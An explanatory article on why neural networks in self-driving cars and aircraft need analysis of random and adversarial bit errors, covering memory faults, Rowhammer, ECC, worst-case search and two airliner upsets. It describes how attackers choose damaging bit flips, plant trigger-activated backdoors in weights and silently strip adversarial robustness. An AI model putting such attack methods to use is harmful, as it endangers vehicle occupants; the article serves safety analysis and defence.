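# Why neural networks in self-driving cars and aircraft need analysis of adversarial bit errors

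## How network parameters are stored and how their bits get corrupted

A neural network is a program that turns an input, such as a camera image, into an output, such as a path for a car to follow, through a long series of multiplications and additions. The learned numbers used in these operations are the network's parameters. Most are weights, which multiply a signal, and the rest are biases, which the program adds to it. A training procedure adjusts the parameters over many examples until the outputs are good enough. Engineers then freeze the parameters, test the network and install it in the vehicle.

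A computer stores a network's parameters in memory as bits, each a 0 or a 1. A bit flip is a change to a bit that should have stayed the same. If nobody chose its place and time, it is a random bit error, and engineers describe such errors by their rate. An adversarial bit error is the flip that does the most harm, whether an attacker causes it or an analyst assumes it to assess the worst case. Both kinds matter for cars and aircraft because they can occur after the network has passed its tests.

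### What a network computes

Networks work in layers. Each layer takes the numbers from the layer before, multiplies them by its weights and adds its biases. In the common design discussed here, every layer except the last then replaces each negative result with zero, an operation with the name ReLU:

$$x^{i} = \mathrm{ReLU}(W^{i}x^{i-1} + b^{i})$$

Here $x^{i-1}$ is the list of incoming numbers, $W^{i}$ the table of weights and $b^{i}$ the list of biases.

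Zhang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Verification of Bit-Flip Attacks against Quantized Neural Networks*, give an example small enough to work through by hand. The network has two inputs, two middle neurons (a neuron is one position in a layer and holds one number), two outputs and no biases. With both inputs at 1, the first middle neuron receives −0.7 − 0.3 = −1, which ReLU turns into 0, and the second receives 0.3 + 0.7 = 1. The first output is 0, and the second is 1 times a weight of −0.143, or −0.143. The larger output determines the answer, so the answer is the first class. If that weight becomes 1 while the inputs and the other seven weights stay the same, the outputs become 0 and 1, and the answer changes to the second class. One bit flip can cause this change, as the arithmetic below will show.

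Driving networks do the same kind of arithmetic on a much larger scale. Researchers have examined Supercombo most closely for bit flips. It is the network inside OpenPilot, comma.ai's open-source driver-assistance system, which steers and keeps its distance while a human driver supervises. Schmedding, Schowitz and colleagues report in *Strategic Resilience Evaluation of Neural Networks within Autonomous Vehicle Software* that OpenPilot supports more than 250 car models. Supercombo takes in two camera images and some data about the car's state. It outputs a planned path, the lane lines, the road edges and an estimate of the vehicle ahead, which other software turns into steering and braking. Schmedding and colleagues count 5,811,616 weights in its 70 convolution layers, which process the images. At 32 bits per weight, 185,971,712 bits could flip.

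Experiments on Supercombo involve a network far smaller than its successors in OpenPilot. *Lao Siji* (Gao, Liu and colleagues, 2026), for example, builds on a production model named Cinque, which has 352.9 million parameters in its vision encoder and 28.7 million in its other parts. A bigger network has more bits that can be corrupted, but its size alone doesn't show whether each error does more or less harm.

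In aviation, researchers usually study ACAS Xu, a collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft. Its decision logic is a very large table of scores for possible manoeuvres. *Deep Neural Network Compression for Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems* (2018) reports that the table was too big for the avionics of the day, and proposes a set of small neural networks that approximate it. These are research networks, and *Compressing ACAS-Xu Lookup Tables with Binary Decision Diagrams* (2026) offers another way to shrink the table that reproduces it exactly. A bit flip in a plain table affects the system only in situations that use the corrupted entry, whereas a network uses the same weights in every situation.

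The parameters have to stay in memory for the whole drive or flight because the network runs repeatedly throughout. The driving model in *openpilot 0.9.9* runs at 20 frames per second, according to comma.ai's release notes, or 72,000 runs an hour, all with the same parameters. Fetching them from long-term storage for each run would be far too slow, so the computer loads them once into DRAM (its main memory) and reads them from there. Specialised chips also copy weights into SRAM, a smaller and faster memory on the chip itself. A collision-avoidance network would also have to stay loaded, since another aircraft can appear at any moment.

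### What one flip does to a number

The effect of a bit flip depends first on how the computer stores the number. To save memory and energy, many vehicle chips use quantization, storing parameters as small integers instead of 32-bit floating-point numbers. Zhang and colleagues note that Tesla's self-driving chip stores all its network weights as 8-bit integers. In their scheme, each layer has a step size $\Delta w$, the layer's largest absolute parameter divided by $2^{Q-1}-1$, where $Q$ is the number of bits. Storing a weight means dividing it by $\Delta w$ and rounding to the nearest integer. To use the weight, the program multiplies the integer by $\Delta w$.

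The integers are in two's complement, the standard way of writing negative numbers in binary. Every bit has a positive value (1, 2, 4 and so on) except the top one, whose value is negative. With bits $v_Q, \dots, v_1$ from top to bottom, the weight that the network uses is

$$\widetilde{W} = \Delta w \left(-2^{Q-1} v_Q + \sum_{q=1}^{Q-1} 2^{q-1} v_q\right)$$

(The preprint prints the upper limit of the sum as $Q-2$. This must be a slip, since the 4-bit pattern 0111, which its own example correctly gives as 7, would then come out as 3.)

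The 8-bit integer 85 is stored as 01010101, or 64 + 16 + 4 + 1. Flipping the top bit from 0 to 1 gives 11010101, which stands for −128 + 85 = −43. If the largest weight in the layer is 1.27, the step size is 0.01, so this flip changes a weight of 0.85 to −0.43. Flipping the lowest bit instead would change 0.85 to 0.84, which would have little effect on almost any network. The toy network above uses 4 bits and a step size of one seventh. Its weight of −0.143 is stored as 1111, or −1, and flipping the top bit gives 0111, or 7, which changes the weight to 1.

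Flipping one bit can change an 8-bit weight by at most 128 steps, which is slightly more than the largest weight in its layer.

Floating-point numbers have no such limit. A 32-bit floating-point number has 1 sign bit, 8 exponent bits and 23 mantissa bits. *Groundhog Bit-Flip Attack* (2026) uses this layout to explain why flips differ so much in effect. The mantissa holds the digits, and the exponent field minus 127 gives the power of two that multiplies them. The number 0.5 is $1.0 \times 2^{-1}$, so its exponent field is 126, or 01111110 in binary. Flipping the top exponent bit changes the field to 11111110, or 254, and the number becomes $2^{254-127} = 2^{127}$, about $1.7 \times 10^{38}$.

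Unless the signal that this weight multiplies is zero, the product is far larger than everything else in the sum. The top exponent bit is 0 for every weight smaller than 1 in size, which includes most trained weights, so nearly every weight in a floating-point network has one bit that makes it vastly larger when flipped. For weights from 1 up to 2, the same flip gives infinity or "not a number", and larger weights shrink to almost nothing. Flipping the sign bit of 0.5 gives −0.5, and flipping its last mantissa bit changes it by about 0.00000006. *ROBBIN* (2026) also describes mantissa flips as causing small disturbances, exponent flips as changing values by orders of magnitude, and sign flips as inverting them.

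Quantization therefore removes the largest errors, and Zhang and colleagues agree that it makes networks harder to break, though they maintain that networks can still be broken. It also makes the remaining errors harder to detect. A simple range check on the network's intermediate results can catch a value of $10^{38}$, but it would miss an erroneous −0.43 because that value is within the normal range.

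### Why bits flip

Radiation is the best-known cause of corrupted bits. A single-event upset occurs when one energetic particle strikes a chip and changes a stored bit. *Towards a Safety Case for Hardware Fault Tolerance in Convolutional Neural Networks* (2021) explains that the particles can be neutrons from cosmic rays or alpha particles from radioactive traces in the chip's own materials. A DRAM cell stores its bit as charge on a tiny capacitor behind a transistor. In Semiconductor Engineering's *The One Bit Problem That Can Break a System*, Christopher Egan of the inspection company Nordson explains that a particle can add enough charge to fill an empty capacitor, which changes a 0 to a 1. In the same article, Helmut Puchner of the chip maker Infineon calls DRAM cells relatively stable and points instead to the control logic around them, where a particle can cause a failure that only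 switching the power off and on will clear.

Low supply voltage also causes bit errors. Designers sometimes lower the voltage deliberately to save power, because a chip's power use falls with the square of the voltage. Below the lowest voltage at which a memory works without errors, the rate of bit flips rises exponentially as the voltage drops (Stutz, Chandramoorthy and colleagues, 2021, *Random and Adversarial Bit Error Robustness*). Small manufacturing differences determine which cells fail first, and a cell that fails at one voltage will usually fail at any lower one. A vehicle's designers can choose not to run the memory at such low voltages, but they would still have to account for a faulty power supply and for an attacker who gains control of the voltage setting.

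Chips also age, and some leave the factory with weak or defective cells. Such a cell may return the wrong bit again and again.

Rowhammer flips bits in DRAM without radiation or a power-supply fault. DRAM cells leak charge, so the memory refreshes them at regular intervals. Repeatedly reading certain rows of cells disturbs the neighbouring rows, and bits there flip if the disturbance builds up faster than the refresh can correct it. An attacker can do this in software, without touching the machine. However, the attacker can't freely choose which bits to flip, because the cells that flip, and the direction in which they flip, differ from one device to the next. *ROBBIN* identifies this variation as an obstacle to any attack that has to work on every device.

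Finally, an attacker can briefly disturb the power or clock lines. The clock times a chip's operations, and if a pulse comes too early, the processor may not finish reading from memory, Sylvain Guilley of the security company Secure-IC told Semiconductor Engineering. A glitch while a network is loading could leave a parameter with the wrong value.

Several of these causes can be accidental or deliberate, and the two call for different analysis. Stutz and colleagues model random bit errors by letting every stored bit flip with the same probability *p*. For adversarial bit errors, they limit the total number of flipped bits in the network and search within that limit for the flips that raise the network's error most. Marc Witteman of Keysight, who tests chips for security, argues in Semiconductor Engineering that a device that withstands random faults for long enough has shown that it copes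 with the faults that occurred, while an attacker will target the moment when it is most vulnerable. The tester has to find that moment first or try everything. Schmedding and colleagues estimate that a driving network has billions of possible faults and that an exhaustive analysis would take thousands of years.

### What error-correcting codes catch

The standard defence against memory errors is an error-correcting code (ECC), which stores extra bits alongside the data. The usual kind, SECDED, corrects one flipped bit per word and detects two. A common layout adds 8 check bits to each 64-bit word of data. Each check bit records whether a particular selection of the data bits contains an odd or even number of ones. When the processor reads the word, the memory controller recomputes the check bits and compares them with the stored ones. A single flip produces a pattern of mismatches unique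 to its position, so the controller can flip that bit back.

Suppose a word holds eight 8-bit weights, one of which is 85, and a particle flips that weight's top bit. The controller finds the position and restores the 0, so the network receives 85. If a second bit in the same word has also flipped, in this weight or another, the mismatches fit no single position. The controller can then report the error but not repair it, and the correct values are lost until they are reloaded. Three flips are worse, because they can pass for a single flip somewhere else and lead the controller to "correct" a bit that was right. Schmedding and colleagues class triple flips as undetectable.

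The chance of two flips in one word depends heavily on the error rate. Stutz and colleagues calculate that if each bit flips with a probability of 1%, 13.5% of 64-bit words will contain two or more errors. Rates that high occur in memory run at a voltage far below its safe minimum. At a rate of one in a million, only about two words in a billion would contain that many errors. Both figures are correct only if flips are independent, but a single particle can upset several neighbouring cells, and an attacker who knows about the error-correcting code will aim for two flips in one word.

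For this reason, the main fault-injection experiments on OpenPilot, which introduce errors deliberately, flip two bits at a time. Schmedding and colleagues put both flips in a single weight. *Spatiotemporal-Aware Bit-Flip Injection on DNN-based Advanced Driver Assistance Systems* (Zhao, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) flips two bits that may be in different weights, on the grounds that double flips evade correction. They do so only if both bits are in the same memory word, and even then the memory detects the error. The experiments are therefore most relevant to a car whose memory has no ECC, or whose software keeps driving after the memory reports an error it could not correct.

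### How long the damage lasts

A particle can also strike during a calculation and change a temporary value, which may make one output wrong. A twentieth of a second later, OpenPilot runs its network again on new camera images, and the wrong value is gone. The error may still affect later runs, because Supercombo passes some of its internal state from one run to the next, but the program is undamaged.

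A bit flip in a stored parameter outlasts the particle strike that caused it, because the network does not overwrite its parameters in normal operation. It uses the wrong value in every later frame until something corrects or reloads it. Zhao and colleagues base their fault model on this persistence. A car that drifts toward the edge of its lane because of an error in a single frame can recover in the next, but a corrupted weight may repeat the error in the frames that follow. If the flip affects only the copy in a chip's fast memory, it lasts until a fresh copy arrives from DRAM. If the memory cell itself is defective, reloading helps only briefly, because the correct value returns to the same cell.

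### The safety argument

The case for analysing bit errors in these networks rests on four premises.

1. A network's parameters, together with its input, decide its output.
2. The parameters can change after the network has won approval and gone into service.
3. A few changed bits, among many millions, can be enough to make the output dangerous.
4. Ordinary testing runs the intact network on many inputs, and so examines only the parameters that the engineers installed.

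If all four premises hold, good test results alone do not justify trusting the network on the road or in the air, and somebody must also examine corrupted versions of it. The first premise describes how networks work. The fourth is true of tests of the network, but not of safety engineering as a whole. *Towards a Safety Case for Hardware Fault Tolerance in Convolutional Neural Networks* treats protection against hardware faults as something certification already requires, along with robustness against unfamiliar or hostile inputs. The second and third depend on how often flips get past the ECC in a particular machine and how many bits in a given network are dangerous. Most flips surely have almost no effect, as the low-order bits in the examples suggest. If the dangerous bits are rare, a random error in one car will probably miss them, and so will a test with random errors. An attacker who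 has studied the network would target them directly, so the analysis needs to cover the worst case as well as the average.

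## How corrupted parameters differ from manipulated inputs

Most research on attacks against neural networks concerns their inputs. For example, an attacker can put a sticker on a stop sign so that a network with intact parameters misclassifies it as a speed limit sign. A bit flip in the parameters can cause the same error when the sign is unaltered. The two failures need different analysis, and protection against one may offer no protection against the other.

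Security catalogues cover parameter corruption less fully than input attacks. In *Securing AI Systems*, Kiribuchi, Zenitani and Semitsu (2025) list eleven kinds of attack and separate Rowhammer from input attacks, which they call evasion. They found no counterpart to Rowhammer in MITRE ATLAS, a public catalogue of attacks on AI. In the taxonomy published by NIST, the US standards institute, they matched it only with model extraction, which means stealing a network rather than corrupting it.

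### The two attacks as formulas

Stutz and colleagues write a network as $f(x; w)$, where $x$ is the input and $w$ the stored parameters. For the stop sign, $x$ is the camera image, a long list of pixel values, and the correct answer $y$ is "stop". An input attack looks for a change $d$ to the image such that

$$f(x+d;\,w)\neq y \quad\text{with}\quad \lVert d\rVert_\infty\le\varepsilon$$

The norm $\lVert d\rVert_\infty$ is the largest change to any one pixel. The analyst sets the limit $\varepsilon$ low enough that a person would still see an ordinary stop sign. A sticker needs a different limit because it makes large changes to pixels within a small patch only.

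A parameter attack leaves the image alone and replaces the stored bits $w$ with a slightly different string $w'$. In simplified notation, Stutz and colleagues look for the $w'$ that achieves

$$\max_{w'}\ \sum_{b=1}^{B}\mathcal{L}\big(f(x_b;\,w'),\,y_b\big)\quad\text{with}\quad H(w,w')\le k$$

Here $x_1,\dots,x_B$ are sample images and $y_1,\dots,y_B$ their correct answers. The loss $\mathcal{L}$ grows as the network's answer gets worse. $H$ is the Hamming distance, which counts the bits in which $w$ and $w'$ differ, and $k$ is the maximum number of bits the attacker can flip. The loss is summed over the images because the attacker needs a single $w'$ that does harm across all of them, whereas an input attack has to work on only one image.

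Zhang and colleagues instead set a budget that lets the attacker alter $m$ parameters and flip up to $n$ bits in each. Their default is $m = 1$ because common Rowhammer tools can typically cause only one flip.

Some parameter attacks aim for damage that ordinary use won't reveal. For most images $x$, they require

$$f(x;\,w')=y\quad\text{but}\quad f(x+t;\,w')=y^{*}$$

where $t$ is a trigger and $y^{*}$ the answer that the attacker wants. If the trigger is a small yellow square, the corrupted network reads clean stop signs correctly and reports a speed limit whenever the square is on the sign. *Versatile Weight Attack via Flipping Limited Bits* (2022) describes such planted triggers alongside attacks that need no change to the input, and attacks that alter the answer for a few chosen images while keeping the accuracy on the rest.

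### The sticker and the corrupted network compared

An attacker who manipulates a network's input, for example with a sticker, needs no access to the car. Designing the sticker takes some knowledge of the network, though attackers can sometimes learn enough by submitting images and observing the outputs. To corrupt the parameters, an attacker has to run software on the car's computer or reach its hardware, and has to know which memory cells hold which weights. *Bit-Flip Attack* (2019), which introduced a search for the most damaging bits, therefore places parameter attacks closer to conventional cybersecurity. *Exploring the Vulnerability of Deep Neural Networks* (Sun, Zhang and colleagues, 2020) adds that anyone with access to the stored parameters has already breached the system. This is less reassuring given Rowhammer, which lets an attacker flip bits with access only to neighbouring rows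 of memory.

An input attacker can adjust every pixel slightly and refine the result by following the gradient, the rate at which the loss changes as each number changes. Bit flips can't be adjusted this finely, and the gradient is only a rough guide to the effect of a large jump, such as the one caused by flipping a top bit. Stutz and colleagues therefore let the weights change freely in the harmful direction, then force the result back into the budget by keeping only the $k$ weights that moved furthest and, in each of those, only the most significant bit that changed. They repeat this up to 100 times and try many starting points.

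A sticker on a sign may cause every car with the same network to misread that sign, while a corrupted weight may cause a single car to misread every sign. Stutz and colleagues show how widely the damage from corrupted weights can spread, using CIFAR10, a collection of small pictures in ten classes. They chose which bits to flip using 100 pictures and measured the effect on 9,000 others. With 160 flips, the error rose to 91.18%, about what a network would get by giving the same answer to every picture. They found that forcing a constant answer is the easiest way to do this much damage. However, some manipulated inputs also affect every image, such as a film over the camera lens, and some corrupted weights cause errors only on images that carry a planted trigger.

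The sticker has no effect once the car has passed the sign, but the corrupted weight is still in memory at the next junction. The two also leave different evidence. With a sticker, the camera recording shows the altered sign, and running the recording through a fresh copy of the network reproduces the mistake. After a bit flip, the recording shows an ordinary stop sign, and the fresh copy classifies it correctly. The difference between the fresh copy's output and the car's suggests corruption, but investigators can see it only if the car logged its network's output at the time. The corrupted weight in memory is the direct evidence, and restarting the car may erase it.

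Restarting also fixes the corrupted parameters by reloading them, though an attacker who is still active can corrupt them again. Restarting doesn't fix the problem of the sticker. Someone must either remove it from the sign or retrain the network and update every car.

### Why robustness to inputs does not cover corrupted parameters

Engineers can sometimes prove that no change to an input $x$ up to a certain size will alter a network's answer. Such a proof covers $f(x+d; w)$ for every change $d$ within that size, but only for one set of parameters $w$. If a bit flip changes the parameters to $w'$, the car is running $f(x; w')$, which the proof does not cover.

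The toy network from the previous section shows how much this can matter. When both inputs are 1, it chooses the first class. If each input changes by any amount less than 1, both stay positive, so the first middle neuron stays at 0 and the second stays positive. The outputs are then 0 and a negative number, so the network still chooses the first class. By the usual measure, it is very robust around this input. But the single bit flip that turns one weight from −0.143 into 1 makes the second output positive for all of those inputs, and the network misclassifies every one. The corrupted network would still pass the same stability test, because it gives the same wrong answer for all of them.

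The algebra of a single neuron shows where the gap arises. Let $u$ be the change to the weights. The neuron then computes

$$(w+u)\cdot(x+d)=w\cdot x+w\cdot d+u\cdot x+u\cdot d$$

Robustness to input changes limits $w\cdot d$, the effect of an input change $d$ through the weights $w$. The effect of a weight change $u$ on the original input $x$ is $u\cdot x$, which does not depend on $d$. It therefore remains even when the image is clean, and it grows with the signal that the altered weight multiplies.

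Tsai, Hsu and colleagues (2021), in *Non-Singular Adversarial Robustness of Neural Networks*, work this out for networks of many layers. Suppose each input number can change by $\varepsilon_x$ and each weight in one layer, other than the last, by $\varepsilon_w$. The gap between the scores of two classes can then shift by at most

$$C\,\big(\varepsilon_w\lVert z\rVert_1+\varepsilon_x P\,(\lVert W\rVert_\infty+r\,\varepsilon_w)\big)$$

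$C$ measures how strongly the layers after the altered one amplify an error, and $P$ measures the same for the layers before it. $\lVert z\rVert_1$ is the total size of the signals entering the altered layer, $\lVert W\rVert_\infty$ is the largest total weight on any of its neurons, and $r$ is the number of signals each neuron receives. Setting $\varepsilon_w$ to zero gives the limit for an input attack alone, $C\varepsilon_x P\lVert W\rVert_\infty$. Setting $\varepsilon_x$ to zero gives the limit for altered weights alone, $C\varepsilon_w\lVert z\rVert_1$, which depends on $\varepsilon_w$ and $\lVert z\rVert_1$, neither of which appears in the input limit. The formula suits small disturbances better than bit flips. To cover a flip in the top bit of one weight, $\varepsilon_w$ must be as large as the resulting change, and the limit then covers a change of that size in every weight in the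 layer at once.

An attacker can also use bit flips to remove a network's protection against input attacks. *Stealthy Attack on Algorithmic-Protected DNNs via Smart Bit Flipping* (2021) did this to networks hardened with TRADES, a training method for resisting altered images. Thirty flips were enough in one small network with 61,706 weights. Across the networks tested, accuracy on clean images fell by no more than 1%, while robustness to altered images fell by 59.9% to 72.9%. A sign-recognition network corrupted this way would still read clean stop signs, so a routine accuracy check would reveal almost nothing wrong, but stickers it used to resist would now fool it.

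A proof of robustness therefore has to start again for each $w'$. Zhang and colleagues compare their method with a simple baseline that does this by building a new network for every possible bit flip and checking the robustness of each.

### Whether training against one threat helps against the other

The standard defence against input attacks is adversarial training, in which the training examples include images altered to mislead the network. The few experiments that have tested this defence against bit errors suggest that it doesn't help, and that it may make networks more vulnerable to them.

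Tsai and colleagues trained small networks to recognise handwritten digits from the MNIST dataset. They trained some normally, some to withstand altered inputs, and some to withstand altered weights. They then attacked inputs and weights together, at varying strengths. The networks trained against altered inputs were at least as vulnerable to weight changes as the normally trained ones. Training against altered weights also did not make networks more robust to altered inputs.

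Dangarikar and Merkel (2026), in *Understanding Fault Tolerance of Adversarially Robust Pruned Models*, repeated part of this test on convolutional networks, the type used for images, again with MNIST. They set a growing share of the weights to zero, as happens in some faulty hardware, instead of adjusting them slightly. The adversarially trained networks began to fail at lower fault rates than the ordinary ones. Dangarikar and Merkel hypothesize that adversarial training moves the boundary between classes away from the training examples, to a position that depends on the exact weights.

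This is weak evidence about self-driving cars. The gap became noticeable only after a fifth of the weights had failed, which is far more damage than stray bit flips would do in a working memory. With 40% of the weights at zero, the adversarially trained network averaged 70.41% accuracy, but the standard deviation over five runs was 31.10 percentage points, so accuracy depended heavily on which weights failed. Neither experiment flipped bits or used a driving network. Still, they show that a network hardened against stickers can't be assumed to be hardened against memory errors.

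Stutz and colleagues partly tested whether training a network to tolerate random bit errors in its weights also helps it tolerate corrupted images. With random bit errors in the images at a rate of 0.1%, the network's error was 11.3%, compared with 10.8% for a network without that training. Only training with corrupted images helped, reducing the error to 7.7%. Random bit errors in an image are much milder than a deliberate attack such as a sticker, so training against weight errors is even less likely to help against such an attack.

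There are mathematical reasons to expect little transfer between robustness to manipulated inputs and robustness to corrupted parameters. Sun and colleagues cite an earlier result that penalising large weights during training can, in some circumstances, protect against small changes to the input, but they show that resisting small parameter changes calls for a different penalty, on the gradient of the loss with respect to the parameters. Adversarial training does not carry over directly either. It alternates between changing the input to raise the loss and changing the parameters to lower it. *Formalizing Generalization and Robustness of Neural Networks to Weight Perturbations* (2021) notes that when the threat is to the parameters, both steps change the same numbers. Tsai and colleagues call such training "not meaningful", which seems too strong, since both Sun's group and Stutz's group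 made it work. They corrupt a temporary copy of the parameters, use it to calculate an update, and apply that update to the originals.

### Average damage and worst-case damage

Sun and colleagues showed early on that random tests can miss how vulnerable a network is to changes in its parameters. They took ResNet-34, an image network that correctly classifies 72.5% of pictures in the large ImageNet collection, and changed every parameter by 0.001. Accuracy stayed within 0.1 percentage points of the original when they picked the direction of each change at random, but fell to 22.2% when they used the gradient to pick directions that raised the loss. Random changes ten times as large cut accuracy to 30.3%, while chosen changes of that size cut it to 0.1%, no better than guessing.

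No practical number of random changes to a network's parameters would come close to the worst case. A network with $N$ parameters can change in $N$ independent directions, and a random change is almost certain to be nearly at right angles to the one that raises the loss fastest. If $G$ is the length of the gradient, the worst small change of total size $\varepsilon$ raises the loss by about $\varepsilon G$, whereas the average effect of random changes shrinks with $\varepsilon^2$. A single random change of the same size typically has about $\sqrt{2/(\pi N)}$ of the worst effect, which is 0.03% for the 5.8 million convolution weights in Supercombo, the OpenPilot driving network.

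Bit flips differ from these small, smooth changes because they are few and large, and a random flip does have some chance of hitting the worst bit. The gap is still huge. The CIFAR10 network of Stutz and colleagues has about 5.5 million 8-bit weights, or 44 million bits. Random errors at a rate of 0.5% flip about 220,000 of them, and yet the average error over 50 random patterns rose only from 4.32% to 11.28%. The 160 chosen flips that raised the error to 91.18% were fewer by a factor of more than a thousand. (The two results come from separate evaluations, and the error without flips was 4.89% in the second.)

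Random errors can do more damage than this. When the same group used one quantization step size for the whole network instead of one per layer, a tenth as many random flips raised the average error to 86%. A low average error under random flips therefore applies only to the network and storage format tested.

Results from random bit flips can conceal rare, severe failures. *Rotated Robustness* (2026) reports trials on OPT-125M, a small language model, that flipped three in every 10,000 bits at random. Occasionally a trial ended in severe failure, and replaying the flips from such trials one at a time revealed single bits that could cause the collapse alone.

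Not every network has such bits. Raghapur and Stamp (2026), in *On the Effect of Bit-Level Parameter Perturbations in Machine Learning*, attacked two small neural networks that detect malicious Android apps. Performance declined gradually as the chosen flips accumulated, although some layers remained highly sensitive. They note that this contrasts with earlier results on image networks. Their search tried flips only in the weights with the largest gradients and picked them one at a time, so a more thorough search might have found more damaging combinations. Still, the result is a good reason to measure each network instead of assuming that all are equally fragile.

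Random sampling takes many tests when dangerous bits are rare. If one bit in a million were dangerous, Supercombo would have about 186 of them. A thousand tests, each flipping one random bit, would have a 0.1% chance of finding any, and a 95% chance would take about three million tests. Testing pairs of bits this way is even harder, since Supercombo has about 17 quadrillion pairs.

If errors are random, the thousand clean tests would still support the claim that fewer than about three flips in a thousand are ruinous. Multiplying that share by the rate of uncorrected flips gives an upper estimate of the risk. This calculation doesn't work for deliberate attacks, because an attacker who knows which bit turns "stop" into a speed limit will target that bit, however small its share of the memory. Assessing the risk of an attack instead requires knowing how many flips it needs, whether the attacker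 can reach those particular memory cells, and how long it would take.

### The case where nobody is attacking

Some systems have no plausible attacker, such as a flight computer that runs no outside software and has no connection through which anyone could tamper with its memory. If cosmic rays cause its bit flips, planning for the worst flip can seem far too pessimistic, since a single random flip in a network of Supercombo's size has one chance in 186 million of hitting the worst bit. Training against chosen flips can also make a network less accurate when no bits flip. When Stutz and colleagues trained a network this way, its error without flips rose from 4.89% to 5.54%. They concede that their imagined attacker is slightly stronger than a real one, because Rowhammer cannot flip every bit, but they think the assumption is sensible for testing robustness.

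The best reply is that a worst-case result also limits the harm from random errors. If a network tolerates every pattern of up to $k$ flips, random flips can only cause harm when there are more than $k$ of them:

$$\Pr(\text{harm})\le\Pr(\text{more than } k \text{ flips})$$

Suppose, for illustration, that each of Supercombo's 186 million bits has a one-in-a-billion chance of an uncorrected flip during a drive, independently of the others. The expected number of flips is 0.19, and the chance of three or more is about 0.09%. Showing that the network tolerates any two flips would then cover more than 99.9% of drives, without requiring an estimate of how harmful the average flip is.

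This works only when flips are rare. Stutz and colleagues expect 220,000 flips in memory run at very low voltage. Showing that a network tolerates any 160 flips gives no such guarantee there, so random tests work better.

Worst-case analysis also depends less on assumptions about where flips occur, because a limit on the damage any $k$ flips can do holds wherever they are. The usual random model gives every bit the same chance of flipping, but one of the memory chips that Stutz and colleagues examined had errors that lined up in columns. If the top bits of many weights share a column, they can all fail together, and an average over evenly scattered flips would badly underestimate the damage.

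Where no attacker exists, the risk is the rate of uncorrected bit flips multiplied by the share that are dangerous. The damage from the worst flip doesn't measure that risk. But even a small share can matter across a fleet. If a million cars each had one uncorrected flip a year, and one bit in a million were dangerous to flip, an average of one car a year would have a dangerous flip.

Engineers can also use the search for the worst flips to decide which parts of a network to protect. Sun and colleagues found that the normalization layers, which rescale signals between other layers, were the most sensitive part of ResNet-34. When Stutz and colleagues allowed 320 flips in only the last layer of the CIFAR10 network, the error still reached 91.18%. With the flips confined to the first convolution layer, it reached 89.06%. Keeping such layers in better-protected memory would immediately lower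 the risk from random errors. An attacker would then target the most damaging bits left unprotected, so engineers would have to repeat the search on the rest of the network.

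## Aircraft incidents and radiation tests

Evidence about how often random bit errors occur comes from aircraft incidents and radiation tests on electronics. One airliner in 2008 and another in 2025 pitched down without a command from their pilots, and investigators considered whether a particle had struck a computer. Neither aircraft used a neural network, and nobody has proved that a particle caused either incident.

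### Qantas flight 72

On 7 October 2008, an Airbus A330 was cruising at 37,000 feet from Singapore to Perth when one of its three air data inertial reference units began to output false values. These units measure quantities such as airspeed and altitude and send the measurements to the aircraft's other computers. Two minutes later, the flight control computers pitched the nose down in response to false readings of the angle of attack, which is the angle between the wing and the oncoming air. The command lasted less than two seconds, but it threw almost everyone without a seat belt to the ceiling. At least 110 of the 303 passengers and nine of the 12 crew were injured, 12 of them seriously.

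The Australian Transport Safety Bureau's final report, *In-flight upset* (2011), explains how one faulty unit caused the system to fail even though the other two units worked. The flight computers compared all three readings and normally used the average of units 1 and 2. If either of those deviated sharply from the others, the computers used a remembered value for 1.2 seconds. This worked well against a single false spike but failed when a second spike came 1.2 seconds after the first, as the remembered value expired. This was the only known case in more than 28 million flight hours on A330 and A340 aircraft, and Airbus has since redesigned the algorithm.

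The false values probably arose because the unit's processor attached the number for one quantity to the label for another. For example, it could send out an altitude labelled as an angle of attack. The unit marked these numbers as valid and had no self-test for this kind of error. It checked that some values were within range and capped groundspeed at 1,000 knots, but a wrong value within the permitted range passed the check, as the erroneous weight of −0.43 would in the earlier example of a quantized network.

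The ATSB could not determine what started the mix-up. Its investigators rated software bugs, corrupted software, hardware faults, heat, vibration and electromagnetic interference as unlikely or very unlikely triggers. They found "insufficient evidence to estimate likelihood" for a particle strike.

Some of the evidence fits a particle strike. The processor module had no error correction, and switching the unit off and on cleared the fault, as it would clear a flipped bit. But the fault occurred only three times in 128 million hours of operation, two of them in the same unit. The ATSB estimated that a memory chip like the one in the unit would be struck about once in 75,000 operating hours, or 17 years of flying, though it said the true interval could be ten or a hundred times shorter. Two strikes with the same rare effect on one unit would be a remarkable coincidence unless that unit was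 unusually sensitive. The investigators found the likelihood hard to estimate but did not consider it negligible. Neutron levels were normal on all three flights, but this doesn't rule out a strike, because some neutrons are always present.

Some later accounts overstate this as a finding against radiation. *Single Event Upset*, an article from the Belgian space-weather centre SIDC, wrongly reports that the ATSB deemed a bit flip extremely unlikely. The ATSB said that two separate strikes on the same transistor in one unit were extremely unlikely.

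An expert told the ATSB that the best way to test the affected units was to expose them to neutrons with a wide range of energies. Airbus and the unit's manufacturer did not think this worthwhile. They argued that earlier tests had already shown some sensitivity to radiation and that newer units had error correction. They also expected a more common failure, such as a shutdown, to end each test before the rare failure could appear.

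The ATSB's report also describes a less dramatic event that more closely resembles the corruption of a neural network. On 18 July 2008, the self-test in another unit of the same model detected that the program in its working memory no longer matched the permanent copy. The manufacturer attributed this to a single-event upset and had records of about 100 similar events since 2000. A neural network's parameters are also loaded from permanent storage into working memory. The unit detected the change by comparing the two copies, and a system without this comparison would miss it.

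### JetBlue flight 1230

On 30 October 2025, an Airbus A320 on JetBlue flight 1230 from Cancún to Newark pitched down at 35,000 feet in smooth air. The aircraft lost about 100 feet, and 18 passengers and four flight attendants suffered minor injuries, according to US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) findings reproduced on the independent site NTSB Reports. The autopilot stayed on and corrected the descent after four or five seconds. JetBlue identified the second of the aircraft's elevator aileron computers (ELACs) as the cause and replaced it, according to AeroInside's *Jetblue A320 near Tampa on Oct 30th 2025*. ELACs control the surfaces that make the aircraft pitch and roll.

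Four weeks later, Airbus told airlines that one type of ELAC was vulnerable to solar flares when running software version L104. Airbus warned that, in the worst case, the elevators could move far enough to overload the aircraft's structure. European and US regulators issued emergency directives the same day, and the European one required airlines to replace or modify the computers before the next flight. FLYING's *U.S. Airlines Avoid Major Impact From Airbus ELAC Issue* reported that the recall potentially affected about 6,000 aircraft. Within days, fewer than 100 still needed the work. The fix was to return to the previous software version, L103+.

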